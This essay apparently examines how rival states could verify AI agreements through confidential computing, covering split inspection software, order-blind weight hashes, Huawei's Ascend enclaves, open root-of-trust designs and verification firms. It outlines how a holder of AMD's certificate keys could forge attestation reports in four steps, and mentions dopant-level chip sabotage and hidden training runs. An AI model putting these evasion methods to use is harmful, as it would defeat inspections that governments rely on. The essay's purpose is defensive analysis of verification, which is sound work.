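AI companies may agree to publish the program that writes the inspection log, but they will want to hide much of the software that runs their models. They could split the system in two. A public outer program would control the network connection, write the log and apply any safety filter. The secret code would run inside it and could communicate only through it. Inspectors would review the outer program closely and treat the inner one as potentially hostile.

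The inner code could still use the chips for undeclared work, such as training the model further, without sending anything out. The outer program could refuse to save altered weights, and inspectors could re-run a sample of jobs to look for unexplained computing time. Splitting the software therefore leaves less code to review but makes the other checks more important.

Alternatively, reviewers could read the secret code in a sealed room. They could not take a copy, but a skilled engineer from a rival country might remember the most valuable ideas. An AI reviewer that answers only a few fixed questions, like the one Cankaya considers for the auditing environment, could have its memory erased afterwards. Both sides would need to be confident that it could find a carefully hidden fault.

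Secrecy can also weaken the hash that identifies a model. A company that wants to hide how its model's layers fit together might propose a hash that ignores the order of the weights. Gloria Z warns that an underspecified scheme could give two very different models the same hash. For example, a tiny model that calculates 2x + 3 contains the same two numbers as one that calculates 3x + 2. A hash that ignored order would be the same for both, even though they give 23 and 32 when x = 10.

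If the server hashes the weights before converting them to a less precise format, the hash may not cover the model that answers users' questions.

### Who controls the chipmaker's keys

Joint builds would let two states agree on what an honest report should contain. They would still need the chipmaker's certificate to know that a real chip had signed it. Somebody who controlled the keys AMD uses to issue these certificates could forge a report as follows:

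1. Generate a new signing key on an ordinary computer.
2. Certify the key as belonging to a genuine AMD processor with up-to-date firmware.
3. Wait for the inspector's random number.
4. Sign a report containing that number and the approved measurements.

The interposer attacks yield keys only from machines the attacker can physically reach, but anyone who controlled the certificate keys could produce valid reports for any number of machines, including ones that don't exist.

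Gloria Z describes this as possible in principle and does not accuse any chipmaker of having done it. But AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, and Gloria Z thinks relying only on hardware vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable. China would be judging American data centres by reports that American companies had certified. American inspectors in China would have less reason to worry about the chipmaker and more about the machines' owner.

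A register of chip identifiers does not stop the chipmaker from forging reports, because it could certify a second key for a registered chip. Inspectors could also record each chip's public key when they seal the server, and accept only that key. On AMD machines they would have to record the key again after each firmware update, because it changes with the firmware version. The chipmaker could then forge a report only with the original private key, which it might be able to calculate if it had kept a copy of the chip's factory secret.

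If a chip derived its key from its own tiny physical variations, the factory would have no secret to copy. Gloria Z sees this as the way to avoid relying on the manufacturer's word about where keys come from. Inspectors could also watch the factory, but everyone else would then have to trust the inspectors.

Uncompromised keys would not prove that the rest of the chip was sound. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a circuit by altering only its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. This left the circuit's layout unchanged, so the sabotage was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

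### Chinese chips and enclaves

China has its own enclave hardware. Huawei (2025) describes enclaves on its Kunpeng server processors, which use the Arm architecture, and on its Ascend AI chips. Its combined system has a hardware root of trust in both the processor and the AI chip. Huawei says the Ascend enclave protects a model's weights, the user's data and intermediate results during both training and inference. Huawei was still planning confidential computing across a whole cluster.

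Huawei's documentation suggests that its confidential-computing products are at an early stage. Kunpeng's *Feature Updates* lists support for running Ascend inference in confidential containers, but only on a single card. NVIDIA's H100 had a similar limit in early 2024. Kunpeng also offers confidential virtual machines and attestation on its new 950 processor. Another Kunpeng guide covers inference on a different accelerator, the MX C500, inside a confidential virtual machine.

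In *GUARDAIN*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues at Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich present a design that does not require trusting the server's main processor. They built it by modifying the firmware of an Ascend 910A AI chip. The model's owner and the data's owner each send encrypted files to the chip, which cuts off the server's access to the relevant memory, decrypts the files and checks the list of operations before running it. The chip then encrypts the results before restoring the server's access.

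This check is attractive to an inspector because it uses no CPU report that could be forged and covers the model's computation, which NVIDIA's GPU report leaves out. Dhar and colleagues also measured very little slowdown, 0.028 per cent for inference with an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.16 per cent for training a model with 162 million parameters.

However, these are small models, and a single 910A cannot hold one with 70 billion parameters. The researchers also excluded side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing, and assumed that the chip and the manufacturer's signed firmware were trustworthy.

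That last assumption would worry Washington as much as AMD's certificates would worry Beijing. If each country used its own chips, each inspector would read reports certified by a company under the other government's control. Chinese enclaves would be more useful for inspection, because China could use machines it trusts to rerun a sample of American computations.

The four startups offer little help here, because they list only American hardware as supported. Support for Huawei's chips might be easier to add because they use Arm's architecture, and other companies will also write software for Arm enclaves. But Huawei has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019, so an American firm would probably need a licence to work with it. Edgeless Systems might have more freedom, subject to German and European export rules.

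### Open chip designs

If chipmakers published their security designs, both states could at least look for flaws in the same plans. OpenTitan is an open design for a security chip that can serve as a root of trust, and Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into larger processors. Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that such projects were well established and that some open designs had reached commercial products, including Chromebooks.

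That is real progress, and it changed Gloria Z's initially pessimistic view. But a laptop's security chip does a much simpler job than an AI server. An open root of trust would let outsiders study the circuits that measure firmware and protect keys. The GPU, the memory encryption and the isolation between virtual machines could all remain closed, and the manufacturer could still certify a false key.

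According to Baker and colleagues, somebody would still have to develop thoroughly vetted open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing, then persuade the makers of leading AI chips to adopt them. Inspectors would also need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that its layout matches the published design. Even that scan would not detect sabotage of the dopants.

For an agreement in the next few years, Cankaya's cross-checks between separately trusted devices seem more promising than an AI chip that both sides trust. Open designs could still help a state build its own simple devices, such as a processor that only compares hashes, without starting from scratch.

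### What role could a firm play?

One firm could supply the verifier to both states. This would be the easiest arrangement to run, since there would be only one program to audit and repair, and it might prevent some false alarms. Cankaya points out that a failed check doesn't show whether someone cheated, the software misjudged a case, or a cosmic ray flipped a bit. If each state wrote its own verifier, a bug could make the two verifiers disagree about an honest report, and one government might mistake the bug for a violation.

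If rival states shared a supplier, one secret order to the firm or one serious flaw could undermine inspections in both countries, and a company under inspection might buy the firm. The states could reduce these dangers by building the code themselves and running separate copies. They would then depend on the firm for little besides maintenance, so they would have no strong reason to make it the only supplier.

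A firm could instead contribute open components to a system that the states build together. It might write a log format, a reproducible system image or the software that reads chip reports. Each state would review the component, build it and combine it with its own software. A Chinese team could add support for Kunpeng processors without asking the firm, and nobody would have to start again if the firm closed.

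TRACE, a format that Opaque gave away and the Linux Foundation now hosts, is the nearest existing example of a format that no single supplier controls. The Linux Foundation's announcement says that with a neutral host, "no single company gets to define what counts as proof". But the foundation is American, so rival states might prefer to keep the official copy of the format with a body they both control.

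A startup that supplies open components cannot easily charge for code that anyone may copy, so the states would have to pay for maintenance directly. They would also have to review every update, and two national reviews could delay an urgent fix by weeks while attackers studied the public description of the flaw. Open components that read chip reports would still rely on chips that one side distrusts. Supplying open components is nevertheless the most realistic role for a startup serving rival states, because the components could also work with cross-checks that don't depend on enclaves.

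The firms could start sooner with allies or with agreements where less is at stake. For instance, Britain might want to confirm that an American company was offering the same model British officials had tested. Both countries already rely on American chips, and Fortanix already sells to American agencies. Current products could do much of this work, and the income could help pay for open components that rivals might use later.

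Such an arrangement would leave out the states whose restraint the allies most want to verify. It could also create false confidence, because a system can run smoothly for years when nobody is trying to defeat it. Baker and colleagues call for red teaming as well as pilot programmes. The allies could give a red team full control of a data centre, pay it to hide a training run and see whether the inspectors find the run.
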